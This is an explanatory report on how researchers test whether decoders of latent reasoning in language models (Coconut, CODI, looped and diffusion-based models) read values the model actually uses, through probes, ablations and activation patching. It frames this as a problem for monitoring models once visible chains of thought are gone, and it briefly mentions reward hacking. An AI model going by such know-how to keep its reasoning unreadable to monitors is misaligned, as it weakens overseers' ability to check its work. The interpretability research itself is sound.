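# Causal tests for decoders of latent reasoning

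## What is a decoder of latent reasoning, and when is its reading faithful?

Many language models work through a hard question by writing intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this chain of thought, and a person can read the steps. In latent reasoning, the model does the intermediate computation in its hidden vectors instead of writing it out. A decoder is any procedure that turns such a vector into a claim a human can read, such as a number, a word or a full sentence. Whether the claim is true of the model's reasoning is a causal question, and researchers try to answer it by changing the vectors and observing what the model then outputs.

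This matters to people who want to monitor models for harmful or misaligned behaviour. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) points out that latent reasoning removes their main source of evidence, the visible chain of thought. A decoder might recover part of it, but a monitor who trusts a reading whose content plays no part in producing the model's answer may be worse off than one who knows that no reading is available.

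### Hidden states, layers and the cache

The models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position in the text, partly through attention, which mixes in information from earlier positions. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, a long list of numbers (5,280 in Huginn, one of the models described below). After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the final hidden state *h* by a matrix *W* that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, *p* = softmax(*Wh*).

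Attention needs two more vectors, which each layer derives from the hidden state at a position. The key governs how strongly later positions attend to that position, and the value is the content they take from it. The model stores both in the key-value cache so that it need not recompute them for each new token. In *SCIT*, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026) insist on distinguishing the current hidden state from the cache, since an experimenter can change either one without the other. In this report, a site therefore means a particular place in the computation, specified by layer, position, step and kind of vector.

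### Three kinds of latent reasoner

In ordinary generation, a model turns its last hidden state into a token, then takes that token's embedding as its next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) skip the token in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, adds a latent phase in which the last hidden state is fed directly back as the next input embedding. One marker opens this phase and another closes it, after which the model returns to writing text. Each vector fed back is a latent thought, which takes the place of a written reasoning step.

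Hao and colleagues train a model that writes out its reasoning steps to use latent thoughts instead, replacing the steps in stages from the front. At stage *k*, *k* × *c* latent thoughts replace the first *k* written steps, where the experimenter chooses *c*. The loss covers only the text that comes after the thoughts. They note that this objective encourages a thought to help predict that text rather than to compress the step it replaced. So the training doesn't guarantee that the second thought represents the second step, or anything a person would call a step.

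CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the feedback loop but changes the training. A single network learns two tasks together. In the teacher task, it writes out a chain of thought and then the answer; in the student task, it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. An additional loss pulls the student's hidden states toward the teacher's in every layer, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". A small two-layer network also transforms each latent thought before it re-enters the model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, CODI built on GPT-2 answered 43.7% correctly, against 44.1% for a GPT-2 that writes its steps and 19.1% for one that answers immediately. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, but most causal tests of decoders use models of about this size, on arithmetic or on puzzles about paths through a graph.

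Looped models, or recurrent-depth models, add depth, whereas Coconut and CODI add positions. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model with three parts. A two-layer prelude turns the input into vectors *e*. A four-layer core block *R* then repeatedly updates a state that starts as random noise, computing *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁). A two-layer coda converts the last state into next-token probabilities. With 32 iterations, the eight layers unfold into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Here one iteration counts as one latent thought.

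The Ouro models, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), loop the entire stack of layers. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter version, according to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026). Zhu and colleagues report results with four loops. After every loop, an output layer predicts the next token and a gate estimates whether to stop, and the training loss covers the prediction at each loop. Ouro's output layer therefore has a trained meaning after every loop, whereas Coconut leaves the next-token distribution undefined during the latent phase and computes it only for probing. But that trained meaning is a guess at the next token, which need not be an intermediate result. Looping also multiplies the places where a value could be stored, because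 standard implementations keep separate keys and values for each layer and each loop, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes.

A third family generates its thoughts in a latent space that another network has learned beforehand. *LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses data into vectors and a decoder network reconstructs the data from them. The encoder turns each sentence of a written solution into a block of vectors. A diffusion model then learns to produce such blocks by removing noise step by step, given the question and the earlier blocks, and writes the answer from the result. FLaRe, developed in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026), follows the same plan but uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and compresses the whole chain into eight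 vectors of 512 numbers each.

### The decoders in use

The simplest decoder, called the logit lens or vocabulary projection, is already part of the model. It applies *W* to a hidden state that would not otherwise be turned into a token, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, illustrate it with a problem about how long Carmen takes to finish 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. A written solution would compute 30 and 40, then add them to get 70, and all three numbers appear among the top tokens of the latent thoughts.

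For CODI, Shen and colleagues examined the top five decoded tokens on problems the model got right. The decoded intermediate results matched the reference solution in 97.1% of one-step problems, 83.9% of two-step problems and 75.0% of three-step problems. For Huginn, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports little evidence of structured latent reasoning on arithmetic from the logit lens or a variant that uses the coda, but notes that such reasoning may still be present. Finding nothing with these methods is hard to interpret because the output layer picks up only what lies along the directions it uses to score tokens.

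A linear probe avoids that restriction. Researchers run the model on many problems, record the hidden state *h* at some site, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h* + *b* approximates a quantity they already know. (For categories, they fit a classifier instead.) The probe can find a value encoded along any direction. But the researchers choose the quantity, and the fitted probe outputs a number for it on every input, even when the model doesn't represent that quantity. The number is therefore credible only if the probe is accurate on problems that weren't used to fit it.

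Some decoders are trained together with the latent thoughts they read. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that Coconut's training could collapse. With five latent thoughts, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%, and the thoughts became nearly alike, decoding to numbers with almost no operators. To prevent this, they added a second language model that receives only the *k*-th latent thought and has to write the *k*-th step of the reference solution. Its errors are backpropagated into the main model, so training also changes the thoughts until the second model can read them. This raised Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2 on the GSM8K test problems from 36.6% to 44.8%. After training, the second model can be removed for speed or kept as a decoder.

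There is more reason to trust such a decoder than the logit lens to find the step in the thought, because training put it there. But training doesn't ensure that the model uses the step to reach its answer. The total loss is a weighted sum of one term for the readable steps and one for the answer, and neither term penalises a model that makes its thoughts readable but gets its answer some other way.

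LaDiR and FLaRe also come with a decoder, the one from the VAE. Ouali and colleagues scored the same FLaRe thoughts by the model's own answer and by the final answer in the decoded chain. The model's answer was correct on 59.1% of GSM8K problems and the decoder's on 62.6%, so on at least 3.5% of the problems the decoder's answer was correct and the model's was wrong. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can turn a vector that is only close to a valid one into a well-formed chain. The decoder is also larger, with 3 billion parameters to the model's 1 billion. When a decoder repairs what it reads, it is harder to tell from the decoded chain what the model did.

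The most flexible decoders are language models that describe activations, a network's internal vectors. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a model, called an oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. In one demonstration, the model being studied plays the game Taboo and must hint at the word "tree" without saying it; the oracle identifies both the goal and the secret word. Such a decoder is appealing because a user can ask it anything, but it is hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text.

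### What a decoded "5" can mean

Ding and colleagues use an arithmetic problem that asks how many balls Alice has left if she starts with 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones. Suppose that a latent reasoning model correctly answers 13, and that a decoder applied to one of its latent thoughts outputs "5". The conclusion that the model worked out 7 − 2 = 5 and then added 8 combines several claims that need different evidence.

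The weakest claim is that the value is present, meaning that the hidden state at that site carries information that determines how many red balls are left. One correct reading can't establish even this, because a decoder that tends to output small numbers will sometimes be right. The reading has to change correctly with the story, including on problems that weren't used to fit the decoder. If Alice gives away 3 red balls, for example, the decoder should read "4".

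Saying that the model computed the value is a stronger claim. A hidden state can contain a 7 and a 2 without the model having subtracted one from the other, and the decoder may then do the subtraction. This is an obvious risk when the decoder is a language model, and with FLaRe's decoder, which also receives the question when it writes its chain in ordinary prose. It is less obvious that a linear probe can do the same. If one direction *u* in the hidden state *h* gives the starting number of red balls (*u·h* = 7) and another direction *v* gives the number that Alice hands over (*v·h* = 2), then the probe *w* = *u* − *v* outputs exactly 5. It will be right on every such problem because it does the subtraction itself.

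The last claim is that the model uses the value, meaning that the 13 depends on the 5. The model might instead add 7 and 8 to get 15 and then subtract 2. A 5 could still be present, and the model could even have computed it, without it contributing to the output. For Aswal and colleagues, the central distinction in interpreting such models is between information that is observable in the activations and information that is causally used. Testing for use means intervening on the state, for instance by swapping in the value from a different problem.

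A model can also use a value without computing it. The number of blue balls, 8, is presumably both present and used, but the model didn't have to compute it because the question states it.

A faithful readout is a decoded claim that names a value the model holds at that site and uses to produce its output. Faithfulness therefore depends on the site. A "5" could be faithful in the second latent thought and unfaithful in the fourth, if the fourth holds only a leftover copy that no later step uses. A sentence can also be partly faithful. "Alice has 5 red balls left, so add the 8 blue ones" names two values and an operation, and testing the 5 doesn't show whether the addition is faithful.

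An explanation is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Here "5" is very plausible because it is what a schoolchild would write down. Ding and colleagues, citing Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), distinguish plausible explanations from causal ones and count only the causal ones as faithful. CODI's percentages measure agreement with a reference solution, so they are good evidence that the readings look like sensible working, and some evidence that the values are present, at least in a small model on school arithmetic.

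The two virtues can also conflict. If the model computes 15 as an intermediate step, a decoder that reads "15" is faithful, but a grader whose reference solution contains only a 5 will mark it wrong. Similarly, if the model answers 14 because it computed 7 − 2 as 6, a faithful decoder should read "6" at that step, but a score for matching the correct steps would penalize it.

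## Why does accurate decoding not show that the model uses the value?

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the value it decodes, because its accuracy depends only on the hidden states and the labels. Suppose a linear probe decodes the number of red balls Alice has left from a latent thought, and is right on a thousand held-out problems. Now suppose we prevent all later computation from using the direction the probe uses to decode that number. The model might start to give wrong answers, or it might carry on as before because it never relied on that direction. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases, since neither the latent thought nor the labels would have changed.

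### How an unused value becomes readable

A probe can often read a value from a hidden state because the question determines that value. The hidden state contains much information about the question, and a probe can predict anything that correlates with that information. For example, if people in the problems who start with more balls also tend to end up with more, a probe that finds only the starting number will still predict the remainder better than chance.

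The probe can also do part of the computation itself. A linear probe can subtract, as in the Alice example, and a probe with several layers can do much more. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, warns that a non-linear probe may be highly accurate because it has memorised surface patterns. It also describes studies in which probes decoded significant information from random features, so a probe's score on a trained model means little unless it is compared with its score on random features.

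Training can also leave behind information that the finished model doesn't need. Coconut and CODI both learn to write out steps with the same weights that produce their latent thoughts, so a latent thought may resemble a written step even if the model computes its answer another way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the readability of both models may be an artifact of training them on reference solutions.

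### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Researchers met these problems earlier, when they used probes to look for grammatical properties in a language model's vectors. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) summarises the work of Hewitt and Liang (2019), who introduced control tasks. They gave each word a fixed but linguistically meaningless label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising which label goes with which word, and many probes did it well. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed reporting selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real property and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points.

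Selectivity corrects for what the probe can memorise, but a selective probe may still find information the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which the right judgement never depended on a particular linguistic property. Probes still recovered that property, sometimes with about 80% accuracy, and did about as well as on models trained on an ordinary sample of the same size. The words being probed differed between the training and test data, so memorised words can't explain the result.

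*Amnesic Probing* goes beyond decoding by removing a property from the representation and measuring the effect on the model's main task. This method is an early form of the interventions that researchers now apply to latent thoughts.

Careful controls are useful even when the claim is only that the value is present in the model. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained looped models with 30 million parameters to follow chains of relations between entities, and fitted linear probes to predict the answer on questions the model was still getting wrong. There were 40 possible answers, so uniform guessing would score 2.5%. When the questions were posed in English-like sentences, the probe scored 5.6%, which is more than double chance but only slightly above the 4.8% scored by a baseline that used only how often each answer occurred. The evidence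 was better with symbolic questions, where the probe scored 10.2%, while the frequency baseline and a probe on an untrained model each scored 4.6%.

Some information about the right answer was therefore present while the model was giving a wrong one. That information may have influenced the output a little, but not enough to produce the right answer. Lam-Muir notes that a linear classifier can exploit scattered, partial information that the model doesn't use in its own computation.

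### Search patterns without the recurrence

The best-known interpretations of latent thoughts claim more than that a value is present. Hao and colleagues studied Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles in which the model reads statements such as "Every bompus is a wumpus" and has to say which of two categories someone belongs to. The statements form a graph, and the answer lies at the end of a path through it. The researchers suggested that Coconut performs something like breadth-first search, which examines everything one link from the start, then everything two links away, and so on. On this account, early thoughts hold several candidate paths at once (superposition), and later thoughts narrow them down.

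Aswal and colleagues asked whether the same pattern appears in models that lack the ingredients supposed to cause it. They trained separate models for ProsQA and for GSM8K arithmetic, all starting from GPT-2, and compared Coconut and CODI with four controls:

- The pause model has Coconut's format and training curriculum, but nothing feeds back. Learned embeddings fill the positions where the latent thoughts would go.
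- Mixed-stage Coconut keeps the recurrence but disturbs the curriculum. At each training step it has a 30% chance of drawing a stage other than the current one.
- The written chain-of-thought model learns to write its steps and has no latent training.
- Plain GPT-2 has no training on the task.

To measure the search pattern, Aswal and colleagues let the model take *k* latent thoughts, supply the word "Every", and compute the probability that the model continues with each category *k* links from the start (one link when *k* is 0). If a category's name has several tokens, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. They then compute the entropy over the *N* candidates and divide it by log₂*N*, so 1 means that the candidates are equally likely and 0 means that one has all the probability. They also record how often the most likely candidate leads to the target.

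Coconut reproduced the published pattern. Its normalised entropy fell from 0.47 after one thought to 0.14 after four, while the share of problems with a correct top candidate rose from 65.1% to 92.9%. But the pause model, which has no recurrence, showed the same pattern, with entropy falling from 0.51 to 0.13 and the share rising from 64.9% to 97.3%. Mixed-stage Coconut is recurrent, yet its share fell from 90.7% to 70.9%.

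A model can rank the correct answer first among a set of candidates even when it rarely produces that answer. Plain GPT-2 answered only 2.4% of these puzzles correctly, but its top-ranked candidate before any latent thoughts was correct in 81.3% of cases. The candidates together received only 7% of the total probability, so the ranking compared options that the model was very unlikely to write.

Aswal and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. The pause model again matched Coconut, but mixed-stage Coconut no longer inverted the pattern, starting and ending at about 91%. The evidence against attributing the pattern to recurrence therefore comes mainly from the pause model, which behaved the same way in both families. Few of the 500 test graphs are deep, so 461 problems have at least two candidates to compare after one thought, but only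 182 do after four. Part of the change along each curve, in both families, may therefore come from the change in problems.

Hao and colleagues showed that probability concentrated on a top candidate as the thoughts proceeded, but they did not identify the candidate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe offer a simpler explanation of this narrowing, that the top candidate is the model's final answer. A model that chose its answer while reading the question would produce the same result, and Coconut can answer ProsQA questions without its latent thoughts.

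This doesn't rule out latent search in general. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch and found that its thoughts aligned more closely with reachable nodes than with unreachable ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) also found search in models trained from scratch, but not in fine-tuned models. It is unclear whether that holds for models with more than two layers.

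### The scratchpad in arithmetic

CODI's thoughts decode to intermediate results on arithmetic problems, which suggested that the model uses them as a scratchpad. To test this, Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens at every latent position and counted a hit when a decoded token matched an intermediate result in the reference solution. They also checked for an ordered scratchpad, with the first thought matching the first step, the second matching the second, and so on. For models without latent training, they forced thought positions into the input and decoded those.

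The table gives accuracy on the test problems and the hit rate over all latent positions, in percent.

| Model | GPT-2 accuracy | GPT-2 hit rate | Llama accuracy | Llama hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7.7 | 30.7 |
| Written chain of thought | 41.9 | 28.2 | 53.3 | 27.4 |
| Pause | 26.4 | 62.1 | 26.8 | 58.2 |
| Coconut | 35.7 | 45.4 | 33.2 | 72.5 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 30.8 | 42.1 | 51.7 | 9.0 |
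| CODI | 41.8 | 41.5 | 44.6 | 30.2 |

With GPT-2, the pause model had the highest hit rate and the lowest accuracy of the four models with latent positions. With Llama, mixed-stage Coconut was the most accurate of those four and by far the least readable, although it lost little accuracy when it answered without its thoughts. Plain Llama had about the same hit rate as CODI but solved only 7.7% of the problems, so at least three quarters of its hits must have come from problems it got wrong.

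On GPT-2, CODI's hit rate alternates between at least 70% at one position and at most 0.5% at the next. This pattern can hardly be specific to CODI's training method, even though it looks like a model storing a result, doing something else, then storing another. Coconut's hit rate also alternates, between roughly 70% and 25%, and so does that of the written chain-of-thought model, which never learned to use latent positions. When the base model is Llama, CODI's regular alternation disappears.

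Two of these comparisons are less damaging to CODI than they look. The pause model's overall hit rate is higher only because it is averaged over all positions. At the positions where CODI on GPT-2 does show results, CODI's hit rate is 70–75%, which is higher than the pause model's at any position. The test for order is also too strict. Its scores fall sharply at later positions in every model, which Aswal and colleagues take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. But if CODI stores a result at every other position, its second result will appear in the third thought and fail the test even though the order is right. Most of these problems also have only two or three steps, so the later thoughts have nothing to match.

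### What the controls rule out

A pattern supports a mechanism to the extent that it is more likely with the mechanism than without it. In Bayesian terms, the odds that the mechanism is present are multiplied by the ratio

P(pattern | mechanism) / P(pattern | no mechanism).

Work that examines only latent reasoning models estimates the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The controls estimate the denominator, and for the search pattern the two were about equal. The ratio is therefore close to 1, so observing the pattern barely changes the odds.

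This comparison doesn't make it less likely that Coconut uses the decoded values. The pause model lacks feedback, but it still has GPT-2's twelve layers and answers 95.4% of the ProsQA puzzles correctly. It may work through the graph inside a single pass, and these measurements don't rule out that Coconut does the same. Both models might use the values that the decoder finds. The comparison does weaken the inference that recurrence or distillation causes the scratchpad pattern. Aswal and colleagues leave the cause open, and mention fine-tuning on written steps and the probing set-up as possibilities.

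### Recovering whole solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe test decoding more strictly on GSM8K problems, where the models do need their thoughts, by looking for a complete solution instead of isolated results. Their program lists the ten highest-scoring tokens at each latent position and searches backwards from the answer. For Carmen's puzzles, it starts at 70, looks for 30 and 40, then looks for the numbers that produce each of those. Every number has to appear before the result it helps to produce. The search ignores operators, which the thoughts rarely encode in readable form, and accepts any of several valid solutions.

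Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search on Coconut and CODI, each built on GPT-2 and on Llama-3.2-1B. When the program could take numbers from the question as well as from the thoughts, it found a valid solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, with the highest rate for Coconut on GPT-2. When every number had to come from the thoughts, the rate fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the other three models, which mostly encode intermediate results and not the numbers used to compute them. The search also succeeded less often on longer problems. Between two-step and five-step problems, the rate on the GPT-2 models fell from 99% to 38% for Coconut and from 85% to 20% for CODI, though there were only 13 and 20 five-step problems, respectively.

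For comparison, they searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems. At least one turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists of ten tokens aren't so broad that the search finds just any solution. This control is fairly easy to pass, because a solution to an unrelated problem contains unrelated numbers. A wrong solution built from the numbers in the same question would be a harder control.

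On incorrectly answered problems, the search found a valid solution 24% to 36% of the time. The gap between this rate and the rate on correctly answered problems is Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main evidence that the models follow the expected steps. But part of the gap may arise because the search has to start from the correct answer, which was among the model's top ten tokens in only about half of the problems it got wrong.

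One of the wrong answers shows that the search can find a correct solution even when the model's answer comes from something else. In this problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she must have started with 100 − 40 = 60. The search found this whole solution in Coconut's top tokens, but the model answered 140, which is 100 + 40.

The search can also miss a solution that the model encodes. In a problem about crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. Coconut's readings suggest that it added all three numbers at once, so the search could not find the intermediate 76. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on how interpretable the models are.

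Their other method, forward chaining, needs no reference solution. It takes the highest-scoring whole number at a latent position and lists the calculations that could have produced it. Then it changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded number changes as each calculation predicts. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and a latent thought decodes to 17. This fits both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10, since 10 also appears in the question. Across three such edits, 22 − 5 predicted the new decoded number every time, and 5 + 22 − 10 did so only once.

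On 460 suitable problems, this method verified a complete solution for 67% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when every step had to pass all three checks. It verified 93% when each step had to pass only one, but that rule would have accepted both explanations of the 17.

Forward chaining gives much better evidence that a value is present than a match with a reference solution does, because the reading has to change with the input. But it doesn't show that the model uses the value. An edit to the question can change both the latent thought and the answer even if the answer doesn't depend on the thought. To test for that dependence, researchers have to change the thought while keeping the question the same. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call the evidence from the backward search correlational and do not claim that the models causally use the solutions that either method finds.

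### Decoding as a source of hypotheses

They defend decoding because it produces plausible hypotheses about how a model reached its answer, which can be useful even before anyone has confirmed them. They compare decoding to reading written chains of thought, which aren't always faithful either but have helped researchers notice reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. Readability may also help to predict errors, since both of their methods succeed more often when the model is right.

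A hypothesis based on a decoder's readings makes an intervention much easier to design. A latent thought in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and can be changed in endless directions. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to find that CODI stores the first two results of three-step problems in its third and fifth thoughts, then used activation patching to check that the model needs them. Without the readings, they would have had little idea where to patch or what effect to expect.

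Aswal and colleagues prefer to find the parts of a latent thought that affect the model's behaviour first, and then study the structure of those parts. They accept that researchers can use readable directions to identify candidate variables, but hold that only interventions can establish whether those variables matter. They cite Bhatia, Blank and Nanda (2026), whose readings suggested a strategy that the underlying directions turned out not to support causally.

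Starting from behaviour also has a limitation, which Aswal and colleagues acknowledge. Their method finds directions that the model's output is sensitive to, but it doesn't identify what those directions represent. A direction that affects the answer to Alice's problem might represent the 5, the 15, or nothing a person would recognise as a step. To claim that it represents the 5, researchers still need a decoder to propose that interpretation, and then an intervention whose result would be different if the interpretation were wrong.

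## What do removing and patching latent thoughts show?

What researchers can learn by changing a latent thought depends on what they put in its place.

### Deletion, noise and replacement

The crudest change is to remove the thoughts, either by making the model answer straight after the question or by keeping their positions and setting the vectors to zero. If accuracy holds up, the model can manage without its thoughts. A collapse in accuracy could mean that the thoughts carried information about the problem, or only that the model malfunctions on inputs unlike anything in its training.

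Replacing each latent thought with noise, a random vector usually of the same length as the original, reduces this ambiguity only a little. The position is no longer empty, but a random direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions still looks nothing like a thought the model would produce.

Inserting real thoughts that are unrelated to the problem is more informative. The experimenter can use the same set of thoughts for every problem, or swap in the thoughts from a different problem. For example, the model might get the question about Alice's balls with the thoughts from the question about Carmen's puzzles. Those thoughts are a familiar kind of input, but they don't contain the number of red balls Alice has left. If the model still answers 13, it didn't need its thoughts to provide that number.

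Activation patching can repair a run as well as damage it. The experimenter runs the model on the original, clean problem and on a corrupted version with a different answer. For example, if Alice gives away 3 red balls instead of 2, the answer changes from 13 to 12. The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run (the base) but inserts one activation from the clean run (the source). If the output moves towards 13, the inserted activation carries something that distinguishes the two problems, and the model can use it from that site.

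### Recovered effect

Researchers usually report the result of a patch as a share of the damage it repairs:

recovered effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the model gives the answer 13 a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.70 after the patch. The recovered effect is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean probability, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it moved the probability further from the clean run's. When the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, the denominator is close to zero and the value means little.

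Aswal and colleagues use a version that compares whole next-token distributions. They measure how far a run's predictions are from the clean run's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. They average it over the tokens of the answer and compute

1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted).

This is the same formula with −KL as the score, since the clean run then scores 0. If the KL from the clean run is 2.0 for the corrupted run and 0.5 for the patched run, the recovered effect is again 0.75.

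### Necessity and sufficiency

Deleting a latent state, adding noise to it or swapping it with another tests whether it is necessary for the original output. Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the predicted output. It can be sufficient only in the context of that run, because the patched thought still relies on the model's other computations.

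A state can be sufficient without being necessary. If the model stores Alice's 5 in two thoughts and can read it from either, deleting one does no harm, even though the model needs the 5. A state can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, one thought might hold the number of red balls left and another the number of blue balls. If the corrupted problem changes both numbers, restoring only one thought won't bring back the 13.

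Even full recovery doesn't show what information a thought holds. A thought from the clean run could restore the 13 because it holds the 5, because it holds the 2 that Alice gives away, or because it already holds the 13. All three values differ between the clean and corrupted runs, and a whole-state patch transfers them together.

### Thoughts that matter whatever they say

The difference between needing a thought and needing its content is especially clear in an experiment from *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from SIM-CoT's). *CALR* studies models that learn latent thoughts from pictures of text. In training, a program renders a written solution as an image, an encoder turns the image into vectors, and the model learns to generate similar vectors from the question. Render-of-Thought (RoT) generates 32 continuous vectors, while DLR-SFT picks its vectors from a finite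 codebook. Both models still see the question when they answer, so they can answer directly from it or use their latent thoughts.

Wei and colleagues compare these systems with their own, CALR, on the same 300 GSM8K problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Change | RoT | DLR-SFT | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
| Thoughts deleted | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.8 |
| Random vectors | 1.0 | 52.0 | 1.7 |
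| One constant set of thoughts | 43.0 | 53.0 | 1.1 |
| Another problem's thoughts | 42.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| Original thoughts, question hidden | 2.0 | 1.0 | 61.9 |

Deleting RoT's thoughts cuts its accuracy from 0.43 to 0.01, but replacing them with another problem's thoughts leaves accuracy at 0.42 and 98% of individual answers unchanged. RoT needs something thought-like in those positions, though any problem's thoughts will do. Wei and colleagues describe the thoughts as interchangeable control signals. Someone who ran only the deletion test might well conclude that RoT does its reasoning in them.

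None of the replacements has much effect on DLR-SFT, which answers from the question and fails when the question is hidden. Wei and colleagues decoded its latent thoughts with a text-recognition model that never saw the question, and recovered 53% of the arithmetic steps in the reference solution. The match fell to 13% when they compared the same decoded text with another problem's solution. So the decoder finds real information about the current problem, but DLR-SFT makes almost no use of it. For RoT, the decoder recovered 1% of the steps in both comparisons. The DLR-SFT results come from Wei and colleagues' reproduction of a competing method, so they may not hold for the original.

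CALR trains its model to generate thoughts from which a separate reader network can produce the answer without seeing the question. During training, the reader's errors change how the model generates the thoughts. The resulting model depends heavily on having the right problem's thoughts. When they are swapped for another problem's, only 1.3% of its answers stay the same, while hiding the question lowers its score by only 2.4 points. The decoder recovers 74% of the current problem's steps and 7% of another problem's.

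These tests show that CALR uses information about the problem contained in its thoughts, but not that it uses the decoded steps. Its training also rewards thoughts from which the reader can recover the final answer. A model that stored the answer in its thoughts and then copied it to the output could produce the same results. Ruling this out requires a swap in which the intermediate value and the stored answer predict different outputs.

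Wei and colleagues also tested whether CALR's thoughts build on one another. CALR generates them in four blocks of eight, each conditioned on the earlier blocks. The researchers replaced the earlier blocks only when the model was generating later ones, and kept the originals for the final answer. Replacing them with zeros lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 38.7%, and replacing them with blocks from another problem lowered it to 45.4%. A version trained to generate all its thoughts at once stayed at about 51% with either replacement. CALR's later thoughts therefore depend on the content of earlier ones, as they would in step-by-step reasoning.

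Gradients would have been misleading about these systems. Wei and colleagues used them to measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the thoughts, relative to small changes in the question. The ratio was 1.12 for RoT and 0.26 for CALR, even though swapping RoT's thoughts changes almost none of its answers.

### Coconut and CODI without their thoughts

Aswal and colleagues removed all latent thoughts from the GPT-2 models they had compared by decoding. The table gives percentage accuracy on ProsQA graph puzzles and GSM8K arithmetic.

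| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On the graph puzzles, Coconut and CODI do as well without their latent thoughts as with them. This weakens the claim that Coconut solves these puzzles by searching through its latent thoughts, since it can evidently solve them some other way. On arithmetic, removing the thoughts lowers Coconut's accuracy by nearly four fifths and CODI's by nearly two fifths. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a similar difference between the two tasks.

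A model that can manage without its latent thoughts might still use them when they are present. To check this, Aswal and colleagues corrupted each run with a partner problem that had a different answer, then restored clean activations at particular positions. On the graph puzzles, restoring the thoughts recovered nothing in any of the models, whereas restoring the question recovered a great deal. Coconut's thoughts on ProsQA therefore fail both the removal test and the patching test.

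On arithmetic, restoring any single thought had little effect. Restoring all of them together, with the rest of the run still corrupted, gave the strongest recovery in Coconut, mixed-stage Coconut and CODI. As a group, the thoughts could therefore override a question that pointed to a different answer. Patching them only one at a time would have badly understated their effect.

Removing mixed-stage Coconut's latent thoughts improves its arithmetic by 8.3 points, yet restoring them in a corrupted run steers the model strongly towards the clean answer. The thoughts therefore influence the answer, but on balance they make it worse. One possible reason is that training kept mixing in stages with more written steps, so without latent thoughts the model may fall back on writing out its reasoning.

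Aswal and colleagues also looked for the part of each thought that does the work. For each position, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought on many problems, and kept the directions that accounted for 95% of the gradients' total energy. If *B* is a matrix whose columns are those directions, they changed the thought *h* to

*h* + (*α* − 1)*BB*ᵀ*h*.

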